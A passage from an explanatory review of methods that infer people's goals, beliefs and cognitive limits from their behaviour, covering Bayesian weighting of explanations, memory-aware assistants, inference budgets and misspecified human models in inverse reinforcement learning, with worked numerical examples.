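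In 2009, Andrew Howes, Richard Lewis and Alonso Vera calculated the best policy for a mind that selects one response at a time and for a mind that can select two at once. Both policies produced the slow second response, so we can't tell from the slowness alone which kind of mind people have. Across four experiments, the exact timings fitted the mind that selects one response at a time better, and the predictions accounted for 77% to 89% of the variation in how long the second response took. The comparison assumes that participants wanted exactly what the points rewarded.

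In a study of reading, Lewis and colleagues changed the rewards as well. Participants looked at rows of six four-letter strings and decided whether all of them were words. When the pay favoured accuracy over speed, they looked at each string for longer, as the researchers' model had predicted. Like the canteen's voucher, the pay changed utility by a known amount, which made it easier to see what the limits contributed. A model with realistic delays in planning and making eye movements matched people's timings better than one without them, even when the level of visual noise, the only number not fixed in advance, was chosen to suit each version.

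Their last example shows that an apparent cognitive limit may not be one. Participants see four cards marked A, K, 7 and 2, and say which they would turn over to check the rule "if there is an A on one side, there is a 7 on the other". The right answer is A and 2, because only those cards could break the rule. In one experiment, 4% of people chose this pair and 46% chose A and 7.

Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater argued in 1994 that the popular answer is a sensible way to learn about causes in a world where most things are rare. Lewis and colleagues recalculated the value of each pair under two goals and two environments.

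| Goal and environment | Value of turning A and 7 | Value of turning A and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain information; each property occurs in 10% of objects | 36.4 | 30.3 |
| Gain information; each property occurs in 60% of objects | 46.3 | 86.3 |
| Check the rule; each property occurs in 10% of objects | 99 | 100 |
| Check the rule; each property occurs in 60% of objects | 76 | 100 |

Only the first row favours the popular answer, and it assumes no limit on reasoning. It also predicts that everybody will choose A and 7, but more than half did not. Lewis and colleagues suggest that the others had different goals or minded the effort of further thought. So researchers can use computational rationality to work out what each explanation would predict, but not to decide whether a mistake comes from a limit, a goal or past experience.

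### Keeping several explanations in play

A researcher who can't decide between explanations can still make a forecast by carrying all of them forward:

1. List the candidate combinations of utility, belief and capacity, and give each a weight for how plausible it is.
2. Compute the policy that each candidate would follow.
3. Multiply each weight by the probability that the candidate's policy gives to the observed behaviour, then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
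4. Change the situation in the way the what-if question describes.
5. Simulate each candidate again in the new situation.
6. Report what each candidate would do, together with its weight.

Suppose a woman who works at home always charges her phone in the bedroom. One morning she gets up from her desk and goes to the kitchen. Her husband thinks she either wants her phone and has forgotten where it is (F) or wants coffee (K). He gives each explanation a weight of 0.5 and assumes that whichever is true today will stay true on the following mornings.

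We can compute the policies with the noisy-choice formula, using a precision of 4 and letting her choose between the kitchen and the bedroom. Under F, finding the phone is worth 1 to her, and she thinks there is a 55% chance it is in the kitchen and a 45% chance it is in the bedroom. The kitchen is therefore better by 0.1, and she goes there with probability 1/(1 + exp(−4 × 0.1)) = 0.6. Under K, the kitchen is better by 0.55 because the coffee is there, so the probability is 0.9.

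| | F: forgot where the phone is | K: wants coffee |
|---|---|---|
| Weight before she moves | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability of going to the kitchen | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Weight × probability | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Weight after she goes to the kitchen | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Probability of going to the kitchen after a reminder | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Suppose he reminds her that the phone is in the bedroom. Under F, the reminder changes her belief. If she mostly trusts him, she might now put the chance that it is in the bedroom at 77.5%, which makes the bedroom better by 0.55 and reduces the probability of a kitchen visit to 0.1. Under K, the reminder makes no difference, and the probability stays at 0.9. The forecast probability that she goes to the kitchen tomorrow is therefore 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.58, compared with 0.78 if he says nothing.

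The average is useful if he wants to place a bet, but it hides the most important thing he knows, which is that the reminder will either work very well or not at all. Neither explanation predicts anything close to 58%. If he didn't weight the explanations, he could say only that the answer lies between 10% and 90%, the kind of range the bus company could report without a prior.

### How long the prior matters

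Suppose his wife is known to be forgetful, so he starts with a weight of 0.9 on F. After the same kitchen visit, the weight on F is 0.54/(0.54 + 0.09) = 0.86, and the forecast with a reminder is 0.21 instead of 0.58. Two people can therefore make very different predictions even if they saw the same thing and agree about how each kind of person behaves.

More evidence may bring the two observers closer to agreement. If he gives the reminder and she goes to the kitchen anyway, the weight on K rises from 0.6 to 0.93 for the observer who started at 50/50, and from 0.14 to 0.60 for the one who expected forgetfulness. After a second morning like that, the weights would be 0.99 and 0.93.

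As Florens and Simoni explained, the prior continues to matter when two candidate explanations predict the same behaviour. She may go to the kitchen for the biscuits, not the coffee. A reminder about the phone can't separate these explanations, so their combined weight of 0.6 stays split as he first split it. This does no harm if he only wants to know the effect of the reminder. But suppose the coffee machine breaks, which cuts a coffee drinker's kitchen visits to 0.1. His forecast is then 0.30 if he had assumed only coffee and 0.78 if he had assumed only biscuits. No evidence can add weight to an explanation he left off the list, such as that she is feeding the cat.

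### The reminder as a test

He could also try to find out why she goes to the kitchen. He might watch her for another morning without interfering, put a cup of coffee on her desk, or give the reminder. We assume the coffee would cut her kitchen visits to 0.1 under K and leave them at 0.6 under F. The last column gives his chance of being right if he then picks the more likely explanation. Before he does any of these, that chance is 60%.

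| What he does | Weight on K if she goes to the kitchen | Weight on K if she doesn't | Chance of picking the right explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watches | 69% | 27% | 70% |
| Puts coffee on her desk | 20% | 77% | 78% |
| Reminds her about the phone | 93% | 14% | 90% |

The reminder is the best of these tests because the two explanations' predictions differ most about its effect. The test's value depends on those predictions being accurate. For example, if a forgetful person overlooked half of his reminders, a kitchen visit after a reminder would raise the weight on K to only 79%.

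In this example, the most informative action is also the one that might help her. *Active Inference and Human-Computer Interaction* (Murray-Smith, Williamson and Stein, 2024) describes a theory in which an agent judges each possible action by adding the information it expects to gain to the practical value of the likely results. The paper is purely theoretical, but the phone calculation shows why it makes sense to count both.

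Suppose a wasted trip to the kitchen takes four minutes of her time, and the interruption from a reminder takes one. If she is forgetful, a reminder prevents half a wasted trip on average, which saves two minutes. With a weight of 0.4 on F, the expected saving is 0.8 minutes. This is less than the minute she loses to the interruption, so he should not remind her if he considers only tomorrow.

Now suppose that he will decide after tomorrow whether to remind her on every later morning. If he reminds her tomorrow, there is a 42% chance that she won't go to the kitchen. He would then be 86% sure that she had forgotten, and each further reminder would save 0.7 minutes on balance. Reminding her tomorrow therefore loses 0.2 minutes that day but saves an average of 0.3 minutes on each later morning. Silently watching her tomorrow loses no time but saves only 0.1 minutes on each later morning. With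 four mornings left in the week after tomorrow, the reminder would save 1.0 minutes overall, compared with 0.4 for watching.

### A simulated user with a failing memory

Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, developed this reasoning in much more detail for AI assistants. They too mention a person who searches for her phone in odd places because she has forgotten where she put it. They wanted an assistant that could watch somebody act, estimate how bad her memory was, and track what she currently believed.

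They tested it on simulated users in a T-maze, a classic test of working memory. The user starts in a corridor and can see only adjacent squares. A room at the bottom contains an object, such as a ball. An object also marks each end of the T's top bar, and the user earns a reward for reaching the one that matches the object in the room. The reward is 1 minus a penalty that grows with the number of steps, to a maximum of 0.9. The wrong location earns nothing.

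The user keeps a record of everything it has seen and done, but the record decays. At every step, each stored sighting of the object vanishes with probability θ, so a sighting survives n steps with probability (1 − θ)ⁿ. In symbols, the remembered history h̃ changes according to

h̃ₜ ~ f_θ(h̃ₜ₋₁, oₜ, aₜ₋₁),

where oₜ is what the user has just seen and aₜ₋₁ is what it has just done. It then applies Bayes' rule to this record, as if the record were accurate, to work out where the reward is likely to be. A person with a perfect memory can update yesterday's belief with today's news. This user has to go back over the whole record each time, because losing an old sighting changes what the rest of the record implies. Finally, it picks an action with the softmax formula, using the values that are correct for someone with its own θ.

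Because of that last detail, the user allows for its own forgetfulness. With θ at 0, it steps down to see the object once and goes straight to the matching location. With θ at 0.4, it stays to look several times. A single sighting would survive three steps only 22% of the time, but with two extra looks just beforehand, the chance that at least one sighting survives rises to 37%. With θ at 0.7, it sets off, forgets, and goes back to check. With θ at 1, it skips the room and picks an end at random.

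### Estimating the limit and the belief together

The observer has to estimate θ, which stays fixed, and the contents of the user's memory, which change at every step. Computing the exact answer would mean summing over every possible history of what the user has and hasn't forgotten, and the number of histories grows very quickly over time. Zhu and colleagues approximate the answer with a nested particle filter. The outer layer contains candidate values of θ, and for each candidate the inner layer contains many simulated memories.

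After every step, the computer lets each simulated memory decay at the rate set by its candidate value of θ, works out what a user with that memory would believe, and calculates how likely that user would be to do what the real user just did. It then gives more weight to the memories that made the action likely, and to the values of θ whose memories made it likely on average.

Suppose a user saw the ball once, two steps ago, and now turns back towards the room. Suppose also that, whatever the value of θ, a user turns back 5% of the time if it remembers the ball and 80% of the time if it has forgotten. If θ is 0.1, the user still remembers the ball with probability 0.81, so the chance of turning back is 0.81 × 0.05 + 0.19 × 0.80 = 0.19. If θ is 0.7, the user remembers with probability only 0.09, and the chance of turning back is 0.73. Seeing the user turn back therefore multiplies the odds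 of the worse memory against the better one by almost four. It also raises the probability that the user has forgotten the ball, from 19% to 79% even if θ is 0.1.

Zhu and colleagues used 11 possible values of θ, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and gave them equal weight at the start. An observer who always guessed 0.5 would be wrong by 0.27 on average. After 100 steps, or several trips through the maze, the filter's average error was 0.009. By step 45 the error had fallen 90% from its level after the first step, and by step 78 it had fallen 95%. The estimates took longer to settle and ended up less accurate when the users' actions were very noisy.

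Some values of θ were hard to tell apart at first. In the run that the paper illustrates, the true θ was 0.4, but the weights initially concentrated around both 0.4 and 0.6 because users with these limits often act alike. Further steps separated the two values, so they could be told apart given enough data.

### Advice or a hint

The researchers then trained an assistant to help such users. It had the reward's location but no information about how forgetful the user was or what the user remembered. At each step the assistant could do nothing, take a small penalty to remind the user of something they had seen, or take a larger penalty to tell them what to do. It learned by trial and error which kind of help was worth the penalty.

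The assistant rarely intervened when θ was 0.3 or less. When θ was between 0.4 and 0.8, it gave many more hints of both kinds, often just before the user had to choose a direction. When θ was 0.9 or more, it relied more on direct advice, because such a user would probably forget a reminder at once. An assistant that assumed all mistakes were noise would have had no reason to treat these users differently.

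How well this would work with people depends on how they react to help, which Zhu and colleagues had to assume. Their simulated user always believes a reminder, and follows direct advice only when it is unsure what to do. Otherwise it follows the policy that is best for someone working alone. A real person might ignore the reminders, or come to depend on them and stop trying to remember. *Towards machines that understand people* (2023) makes the similar point that cooperative machines in general have to estimate a person's state and also predict how she will adapt to what they do.

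In *Cooperative Bayesian Optimization for Imperfect Agents*, Khoshvishkaie, Mikkola and colleagues (2024) studied an assistant that plans ahead in this way. The assistant and a simulated user search together for the highest point of an unknown landscape. In each round, the assistant picks one coordinate, the user picks the other, and both see the height at that point. The assistant doesn't know how much the user likes to explore, or how slowly it changes its mind. In the model,

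new belief = α × old belief + (1 − α) × correctly updated belief,

so a user with an α of 0 learns perfectly from each result and one with an α of 1 learns nothing.

Before each move, the assistant draws users from its current distribution of assumptions, simulates what would happen with each, and picks the coordinate with the best average result. This is the procedure from the phone example, repeated every round. Planning helped the pair find the highest point, as long as the user did not explore too much. Khoshvishkaie and colleagues also based part of the assistant's score on its own knowledge of the landscape, to limit the damage from a wrong model of the user, which was likely in the early rounds.

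### What the observer already knew

Zhu and colleagues write that their approach provides "a fundamental user-specific answer to why an action was taken". In the experiment, however, the observer was given most of that answer, including the user's goal of reaching the matching object, how the maze worked, how precisely the user chose, and the exact form of memory decay described above. It had to infer only θ and the current contents of the user's memory. The users were simulated with the same model that the observer used to interpret them, and the true θ was always on the observer's list. The accurate estimates show that the filter works and that behaviour in the maze reveals θ under these conditions.

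The experiment therefore did not infer goals and limits together. If the goal had been unknown, the user with no memory would have been hard to distinguish from somebody who liked both ends of the maze equally, who would also skip the room and pick an end at random. Advice about the direction would help the user with no memory but not the indifferent one. Likewise, a user who keeps going back to the room may have forgotten the ball or may enjoy looking at it. A reminder could help to distinguish these two, as it did with the phone, since only the forgetful user would have a reason to stop going back, but the observer would first have to consider both goals.

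Zhu and colleagues acknowledge some of this. They say that both the user and the observer knew how the maze worked, and that the paper's account of memory is probably too simple for realistic users. People who forget an object may remember roughly what it was, or confuse it with one from an earlier trip, but the model allows neither.

### Fitting the models to people

Researchers have also fitted such models to human behaviour. *Inferring Cognitive Models from Data using Approximate Bayesian Computation* (Kangasrääsiö, Athukorala and colleagues, 2016) is a study of how people find an item in a computer menu. Its model's parameters include how long the eye rests on each item and how likely the person is to recall where an item is. The researchers had only the times at which people clicked.

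Calculating the probability of the data directly is often impractical for a model this complicated. Approximate Bayesian computation replaces the calculation with simulation. The computer tries many parameter values, simulates a user with each, and gives more weight to values whose simulated clicks resemble the real ones. Kangasrääsiö and colleagues report that this improved their estimates, allowed them to compare versions of the model, and worked for individual users and for the whole group.

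The result depends on which features of the simulated and observed behaviour are compared. Suppose a menu has eight items. A user who recalls where an item is finds it in one glance, and one who doesn't reads from the top until she finds it, which takes 4.5 glances on average. A user who spends 0.3 seconds on each glance and recalls the position in half of her searches needs about 0.83 seconds on average. So does a user who spends 0.2 seconds on each glance and recalls the position in only 11% of her searches. A researcher who compared only average times could not tell these two users apart. Comparing the full set of times would distinguish them, because the first user finds the item in one glance in 56% of searches and the second in 22%.

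Nobody knows a real person's true probability of recall, so researchers can't check an estimate of it the way Zhu and colleagues checked theirs. They can test whether the method recovers the parameters they chose for simulated users, and then whether the fitted model predicts real behaviour. Even if it passes both tests, a model with a different goal or limit might have done equally well. In the experiments on two responses, for example, the fit of 77% to 89% was good evidence for one limit over another only because the researchers had fitted both.

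### The cost of simulating everybody

Each candidate needs its own policy, and computing it can be slow. Zhu and colleagues trained their 11 policies in advance and chose a filter that uses only the values of θ they had trained for. If they had also considered ten possible goals and five levels of precision, they would have needed 550 policies. What-if questions require more computation, because a change in the situation may change what is best for every candidate. For instance, a user who looks once when the room is near the turning might look three times if the corridor were longer, so the old policies would give the wrong forecast.

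Well-chosen experiments reduce the number of observations needed, although they take more computing to plan. In the T-maze, the best corridor length depends on which values of θ are still plausible.

| Steps since the user saw the object | Sighting survives if θ = 0 | If θ = 0.1 | If θ = 0.4 | If θ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 90% | 60% | 40% |
| 10 | 100% | 35% | 0.6% | 0.01% |

A long corridor distinguishes a user with perfect memory from one with slightly imperfect memory, but it is useless for comparing two users with bad memories, because both will have forgotten the object long before they reach the end. An observer who could alter the maze should therefore start with a corridor of moderate length and adjust it as the weights change. To choose well among 20 lengths, the observer would need a policy for every combination of length and θ, or 220 policies in all.

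*Amortised Experimental Design and Parameter Estimation for User Models of Pointing* (2023) deals with the same problem for models of how people point at things on a screen. "Amortised" means that the researchers do most of the computing once, before the first participant arrives, so that the method can choose each new experiment quickly enough to be practical while a participant waits for the next trial. However, this preparation covers only the kinds of user that the researchers thought of simulating.

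## Routes, chess moves and simulated players: inferring goals and planning limits together

The observer in the T-maze knew that the simulated user wanted to reach the matching object, and only had to work out how its memory behaved. An observer of a real person usually has to infer both her goals and her limits from the same behaviour. Machine-learning researchers have tried this with routes, descriptions of colours, chess moves and driving. They have also tested their methods on simulated people whose goals and limits they knew.

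### A walk that ends at a doughnut shop

Alice goes out for lunch. She takes the shortest route to a vegetarian cafe, but just before she gets there she turns left and eats at a doughnut shop. Another branch of the same shop was closer to where she started. Wanting to eat at one place or the other doesn't by itself explain her route, because she walked farther than she needed to for a doughnut and stopped before reaching the cafe.

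Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, used this walk to show how an observer can go wrong by treating every departure from the best plan as random noise. Alice may not have known about the closer branch, or may prefer the other one. She may also have set out for the cafe and given in to temptation on the way.

They use the simulation procedure from the phone example with a longer list of candidates. Each candidate specifies how much Alice values each restaurant, which ones she believes are open, how steeply she discounts the future, whether she foresees her own temptations, and how precisely she chooses.

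Temptation comes from hyperbolic discounting, with the same weights of 1/(1 + t) as in the gym example. Suppose a doughnut is worth 5 to Alice. At the start, the closer branch is 3 steps away, the other branch is 4 and the cafe is 6. A doughnut from the closer branch feels like 5/4 = 1.25, so she sets out for the cafe only if it is worth more than 8.75. Three steps later, the other branch is 1 step away and a doughnut there feels like 2.5. The cafe is still 3 steps away, so she gives in if it is worth less than 10. If Alice is naive about temptation, her route implies that the cafe is worth between 8.75 and 10 to her, which is more than the doughnut she ate.

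That range is narrow, which counts against naivety as the explanation. If the cafe is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 20, only about 6% of naive walkers would take Alice's route. Half of walkers who didn't know about the closer branch would take her route, since they would choose it whenever the cafe was worth less than 10. Ignorance is therefore the better explanation, unless it was unlikely to begin with.

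People who judged the same walk seemed to reason in a similar way. Evans and colleagues told one group that the walker knew about all the restaurants and showed them two earlier trips that suggested a preference for the cafe. This group rated temptation as the most plausible explanation. Another 31 people, without this information, wrote their own explanations. They mentioned ignorance and a liking for the farther branch more often than temptation, and the model gave its highest scores to the same three explanations.

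In a third test, 50 people saw a walker eat doughnuts on two trips and, on another, take a long route to the cafe that avoided the doughnut shop. A model without temptation would imply that she prefers doughnuts and went to the cafe by mistake. The model of Evans and colleagues gave a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the cafe, because she may have taken the long route to avoid temptation. Of the participants, 54% thought she preferred the cafe.

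This is weaker support than it looks. The paper gives a margin of error of 7 percentage points for the 54%, but for 50 people choosing between two answers it should be about 14, so we can't tell whether most people would side with the model. The two figures also measure different things. If every judge had been 59% sure that she preferred the cafe, all of them would have given that answer. Even perfect agreement would show only that the model's inferences match people's, and people's may be wrong. Evans and colleagues said that finding a better standard than human judgement was a priority for later work.

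### How far ahead somebody looks

Alice could work out the best route but may have been tempted away from it. Other people take a bad route because they can't find a better one.

Suppose a woman in a maze can leave by a nearby exit or by a better one eight steps away. If a single corridor leads to the better exit, she only has to consider eight squares. If the path splits in two at every step, there are 510 squares within eight steps of her, and she may give up before she finds the right one. The walk is equally long in both mazes, so an observer who sees her reach the better exit only in the first has evidence that her search is limited, not that she dislikes walking. He can also predict that a signpost would help her.

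The noisy-choice formula can't account for this behaviour, because it depends on how good each option is and ignores how hard the option is to find. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, replaced the noise with a limit on computation. Each person has an inference budget b, which is the number of steps for which she can run a planning procedure before she has to act. The probability of an action is then

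P(action) = Σ P(b) · P(action | reward, b),

where the sum runs over all possible budgets. The computer looks for the reward and the distribution of budgets that make the observed actions most likely. In the general version, everybody in a group shares the same reward and each person has her own distribution of budgets.

Trying every budget separately would normally be slow, but the method uses planning procedures in which each stage builds on the one before. Simulating a budget of 20 therefore also simulates every smaller budget.

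Jacob and colleagues first tested the method on simulated walkers in mazes with five exits. The walkers had budgets of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 steps, and the method recovered these almost perfectly. It predicted 44% of the walkers' next moves. A model based on noise predicted 20%, which is worse than the 25% expected from guessing one of the four directions at random.

Jacob and colleagues suggest that the remaining errors came entirely from mistakes about what the exits were worth. That is probably too strong, because the walkers' choices were also partly random and so unpredictable. But if it is even partly right, the method recovered the limits better than the goals. The method also had the advantage of using the same search procedure as the walkers and the same rule of thumb for judging how promising a square was.

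A budget can also be the number of rounds of reasoning people do about each other. In a reference game, a speaker sees three patches of colour and describes one of them for a listener to pick out. In one example, the target is a bluish purple that she could call "blue" or "purple", and one of the other patches is plain purple. A listener who takes words literally will always pick the target if she says "blue", but only half the time if she says "purple". A speaker who anticipates this, and uses words in proportion to how often they work, says "blue" 67% of the time. With another round of reasoning, she anticipates a listener who has already anticipated her, and says "blue" 80% of the time.

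The observer can't infer the budget from the 80% alone, because a speaker who reasons for only one round but chooses twice as precisely would also say "blue" 80% of the time. The observer could tell the two speakers apart by replacing the plain purple patch with one that people might call either "purple" or "pink".

| Speaker | Says "blue" if the other patch is plain purple | Says "blue" if the other patch is "purple" or "pink" |
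|---|---|---|
| One round of reasoning | 67% | 67% |
| Two rounds of reasoning | 80% | 67% |
| One round, twice as precise | 80% | 80% |

With the second patch, a speaker who thinks further ahead realises that the listener would expect "pink" for the other colour, so "purple" becomes less risky. Greater precision does not reduce this risk.

Jacob and colleagues applied the method to 948 recorded games of this kind, about 47,000 rounds in total, and to chess games between people. In chess, the budget determined how long the computer searched possible continuations before choosing a move. Across the three tasks, the method predicted behaviour at least as well as models based on noise, and the estimated budgets correlated with measures of players' skill, their partners' skill and task difficulty.

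If the budgets measure planning, we would expect them to be linked to skill, but that link could have other causes. A strong chess player also recognises good positions without searching, and a method in which only the budget differs between players may count this as deeper search. The method also assumes that both players want to win, so a father who plays badly to let his daughter beat him would look like someone who can't think ahead.

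### Foresight that changes with the traffic

In the basic version of this model, a person's budget can vary between decisions, but it doesn't depend on the situation. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, let foresight depend on the situation. They cite earlier experiments in which people planned less far ahead under time pressure and stopped considering a line of action once it involved a large loss.

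The data came from two simulated tasks. In one, 52 people crossed a road within 30 seconds and earned points for getting across quickly without a collision. In the other, 47 people drove along a three-lane highway and tried to overtake the other cars.

The method first learns a single reward and four policies for it, each looking a different distance ahead. In the crossing task, the policies add up the reward over the next 2, 3, 5 or 10 steps. On the highway, they look between 2.4 and 4.8 seconds ahead. Each policy uses a learned estimate for the value of everything after that. The method then holds the policies fixed and learns how much weight to give each one in each situation, so that the mixture fits what participants did.

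The table shows how often different methods correctly predicted participants' actions in episodes that had played no part in the training.

| Method | Crossing the road | Driving |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited foresight | 55% | 63% |
| One limited depth throughout | 61% | 65% |
| Mixture of depths, fixed within each episode | 62% | 68% |
| Mixture of depths that varies with the situation | 65% | 72% |
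| Imitation, with no reward or planning | 69% | 79% |

Letting foresight vary with the situation improved predictions by three or four percentage points over a mixture that stayed fixed within each episode. Plain imitation, which learns only which action people take in each situation, predicted best, but the learned reward contains information about why they take it. In all ten types of crossing situation that Kim and colleagues compared, the reward favoured stepping forward over waiting, although participants waited more often than they stepped forward in six of them. Presumably they waited to get across safely, not because they liked waiting.

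It is less clear that the method finds the right reward or the right depth. When Kim and colleagues retrained it from a different random starting point, the new rewards for the crossing task correlated only about 0.80 with the original ones. The rewards from the method that assumes unlimited foresight correlated 0.75 with the original ones, so assuming a different kind of planner changed the rewards only slightly more than retraining did.

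Kim and colleagues also tested whether the method could recover known depths. They simulated participants with the fitted model and estimated the depths again from the simulated behaviour. The estimates ranked the simulated participants well by how much their foresight changed near a vehicle, with a correlation of 0.90 for crossing and 0.77 for driving. They were less reliable for how much each participant's foresight varied overall, with a correlation of 0.59. Even when the simulated participants' foresight did not depend on the situation, the estimates still varied more than half as much as in the original simulations.

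In this test the four policies were already known and the simulated people used exactly those policies, so the test doesn't show that the method can recover a person's reward and foresight together. Kim and colleagues also point out that a person who simply chooses less precisely near a vehicle could appear to change how far she looks ahead.

They also compared the estimated depths with questionnaires. More anxious people seemed to vary their foresight less when crossing the road (correlation −0.30), but the correlation was weaker and no longer statistically significant after adjusting for task scores. It also depended on how long the last stage was trained. In a version that stopped training earlier and predicted new actions slightly better, the correlation almost disappeared (−0.08). Because the correlation depends on these choices in the analysis, it is poor evidence that the estimated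 depths are real.

### Simulated players with known biases

Jacob and colleagues knew how their simulated walkers searched and only had to infer how long they searched. In 2019, Rohin Shah and three colleagues instead trained a neural network to learn the planner itself from the behaviour of simulated players in small grid worlds. They gave these players biases such as short-sightedness, overconfidence and hyperbolic discounting.

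Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, they had to make assumptions to do this. They assumed that a player plans the same way in similar tasks, and they needed one more assumption to rule out the reversed reward. In one version, they gave the computer the player's rewards in some of the tasks. In the other, they assumed that she planned nearly optimally and started training from that assumption.

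Known rewards help because they expose the bias. Suppose we know that a player wants coins in ten practice mazes, but she ignores every coin more than four steps away. If she then ignores something five steps away in an eleventh maze, where we don't know what she wants, we know not to conclude that she dislikes it.

Learning the planner could lead to better estimates of the reward than assuming the wrong bias. But the neural network was only an approximate planner, and the harm from replacing an exact calculation with it outweighed the benefit of learning the bias. Shah and his colleagues concluded that, for the foreseeable future, researchers would need to compromise between learning everything from data and relying on what they already know about human biases.

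Later work has mostly looked for that compromise. Jarrett and colleagues divide a planner's parameters into those the researcher fixes as a standard and those the computer learns from behaviour. For instance, a researcher could fix what doctors want and learn how flexible their decisions are or how biased their beliefs are. They prefer simple models whose parameters people can understand, and they criticise neural planners because nobody can tell from them what the bias is. Kim and colleagues' four depths are a compromise of this kind. They also cite another example, a 2024 method for predicting routes in Google Maps that looks only ten steps ahead and does at least as well as one with unlimited foresight.

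### When the assumed person is slightly wrong

Every compromise leaves the researcher with assumptions that may be wrong, and a small mistake can greatly change the inferred reward. Suppose a woman's discount factor is 0.9 for each step, so she would give up at most about 12 now for a prize worth 100 to her in 20 steps, because 100 × 0.9²⁰ ≈ 12. An observer who knows this limit but thinks her discount factor is 0.95 will conclude that the prize is worth only 34 to her, because 34 × 0.95²⁰ ≈ 12. If she is offered a choice between the prize and 50, both immediately, he will wrongly predict that she will take the 50.

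Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate studied such mistakes systematically in 2023 and found that the standard models can rank policies wrongly if the observer is even slightly mistaken about the discount factor or about how actions lead from one situation to another. The noisy-choice model still ranks policies correctly if the observer is mistaken about precision, because that mistake only rescales the rewards. As in the lunch example, though, rescaling can spoil a prediction about a change worth a known number of euros.

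Mistakes about rare behaviour can be just as serious. Suppose a cyclist values staying in her lane 14 units more than cutting across the traffic, and her precision is 1. The noisy-choice formula predicts that she will cut across at about one junction in a million, but through inattention she does so at one in a thousand. The formula is wrong about only a thousandth of her behaviour, yet an observer who relies on it will infer a gap of 6.9 units between the two options, about half the true size. He would infer the same figure if the true gap were 28 units and she still cut across at one junction in a thousand.

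Joey Hong, Kush Bhatia and Anca Dragan proved more generally in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that, in the worst case, a tiny error in the model of a person's behaviour can produce an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. They also found reasonable conditions under which the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model. A better model of behaviour is therefore usually worth having, but a close fit to the data doesn't guarantee an accurate inferred reward.

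More data will not correct the problem. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) studied a learner that chooses the environments in which a person demonstrates a task. They mostly assume that the person does the task as well as possible, apart from a known amount of noise, but they also consider a person who is slightly mistaken about the aim of the task, or whose choices are more or less noisy than the learner assumes. Part of the learner's expected loss then shrinks as the number of demonstrations grows. The rest is proportional to how far the person's own behaviour falls short of the best possible, and remains however many demonstrations the learner sees.

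When the assumed noise level is wrong, the upper limit on the second part grows with the square of the error, so it is nine times as high for a 30% error as for a 10% error. If the error is small, the learner still does roughly as well as the person who taught it.

The result covers only people whose behaviour in every environment fits a single reward close to their true reward. The woman who could find the better exit along a corridor but not through the forks doesn't meet this condition. She acts as if the better exit were worth more than the nearby one in the corridor maze, but less in the forked maze. An observer who ignores her limited search could make a much larger mistake than the result allows for.

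### Choosing situations that separate the explanations

A second maze or a second set of colours is useful, like the second depot in the bus example, because explanations that predict the same behaviour in one situation can predict different behaviour in another.

Villin and colleagues measured how much a variety of environments helps a learner that only has to infer rewards. In one test, simulated people gave 100 demonstrations, and the learner then had to act well in 1,000 new environments. When the demonstrations came from ten widely differing environments, the learner's loss in the worst new environment was about a sixth of its loss when they all came from one. Choosing each environment carefully was only slightly better than taking the ten in turn, so most of the benefit came from variety.

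Choosing carefully mattered more when many of the available environments were uninformative. In a test with 100 random mazes, a learner that picked the maze it expected to be most informative did as well after 20 demonstrations as one that took the mazes in turn did after 100. It often picked unsolvable mazes, which can still be informative. If walls block every goal and the rest of the maze is open, a walker who wanders at random shows that she doesn't prefer any of the squares she can reach.

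These simulated people had no planning limits beyond the known noise. Varied situations are harder to interpret with real people, because a new situation may change their limits as well as their options. If we assumed one fixed planning budget, we would misread a driver who looks further ahead in heavy traffic. This is a reason to let the budget vary, as Kim and colleagues do. But the more freely it can vary, the harder it is to tell a planning limit from a goal. If a driver's foresight could take any value at any moment, it could explain almost any manoeuvre, and we would learn little from her behaviour about where she wanted to go.

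Observers can only combine evidence from several situations if the person wants the same things in all of them. Alice, who eats doughnuts on two days and goes to the cafe on another, may have a stable preference and a weakness for doughnuts, or she may just like variety. Some judges in the study by Evans and colleagues mentioned variety in their explanations. A model that assumes a fixed utility for each restaurant can't represent this explanation, and would have to attribute her changes of mind to temptation, false beliefs or noise.

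People may also have stable goals but attend to different ones at different times. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, describe a person who shows a robot how to carry a cup of coffee across a table. She concentrates on keeping the cup upright and passes a laptop at varying distances. The robot can't tell whether she doesn't care about the laptop or was too busy to think about it. In the model,

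P(demonstration) ∝ exp(Σ aᵢ·wᵢ·fᵢ),

where fᵢ is a feature of the movement such as its distance from the laptop, wᵢ is how much she cares about that feature, and aᵢ is how much attention she pays to it. Only the product of a and w affects what she does, just as only the product of precision and the value gap affected the choice of lunch. If she pays no attention to the laptop, her demonstrations are compatible with any value of w.

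The robot looks for features that vary a lot from one demonstration to the next, which suggests she was not controlling them. It then tells her which feature it is uncertain about and asks for more demonstrations with that feature in mind. Merker and colleagues report that these questions led to significantly better estimates of the reward than asking random questions or simply collecting more demonstrations. They tested the method in simulation and with people teaching a real robot arm.

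The question separates a from w because it changes her attention and is meant to leave her goals unchanged. But it may sometimes change her goals too. A person who hears that the robot is unsure about the laptop may conclude that she is supposed to keep the cup away from it, and start doing so even though she had never minded the cup being near it.

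## A language model that predicts choices without naming goals or limits

The methods in the previous section all model a person's goals and limits and fit both to her behaviour. But in Kim and colleagues' crossing and driving tasks, plain imitation, which includes neither, gave the most accurate predictions. This raises the question of whether we need to ask what people want or how far ahead they can think if a program can predict what they will do.

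*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, July 2025) introduced Centaur, a program that takes this approach to psychology experiments in general. Centaur is a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict what comes next.

### Ten million choices written out as text

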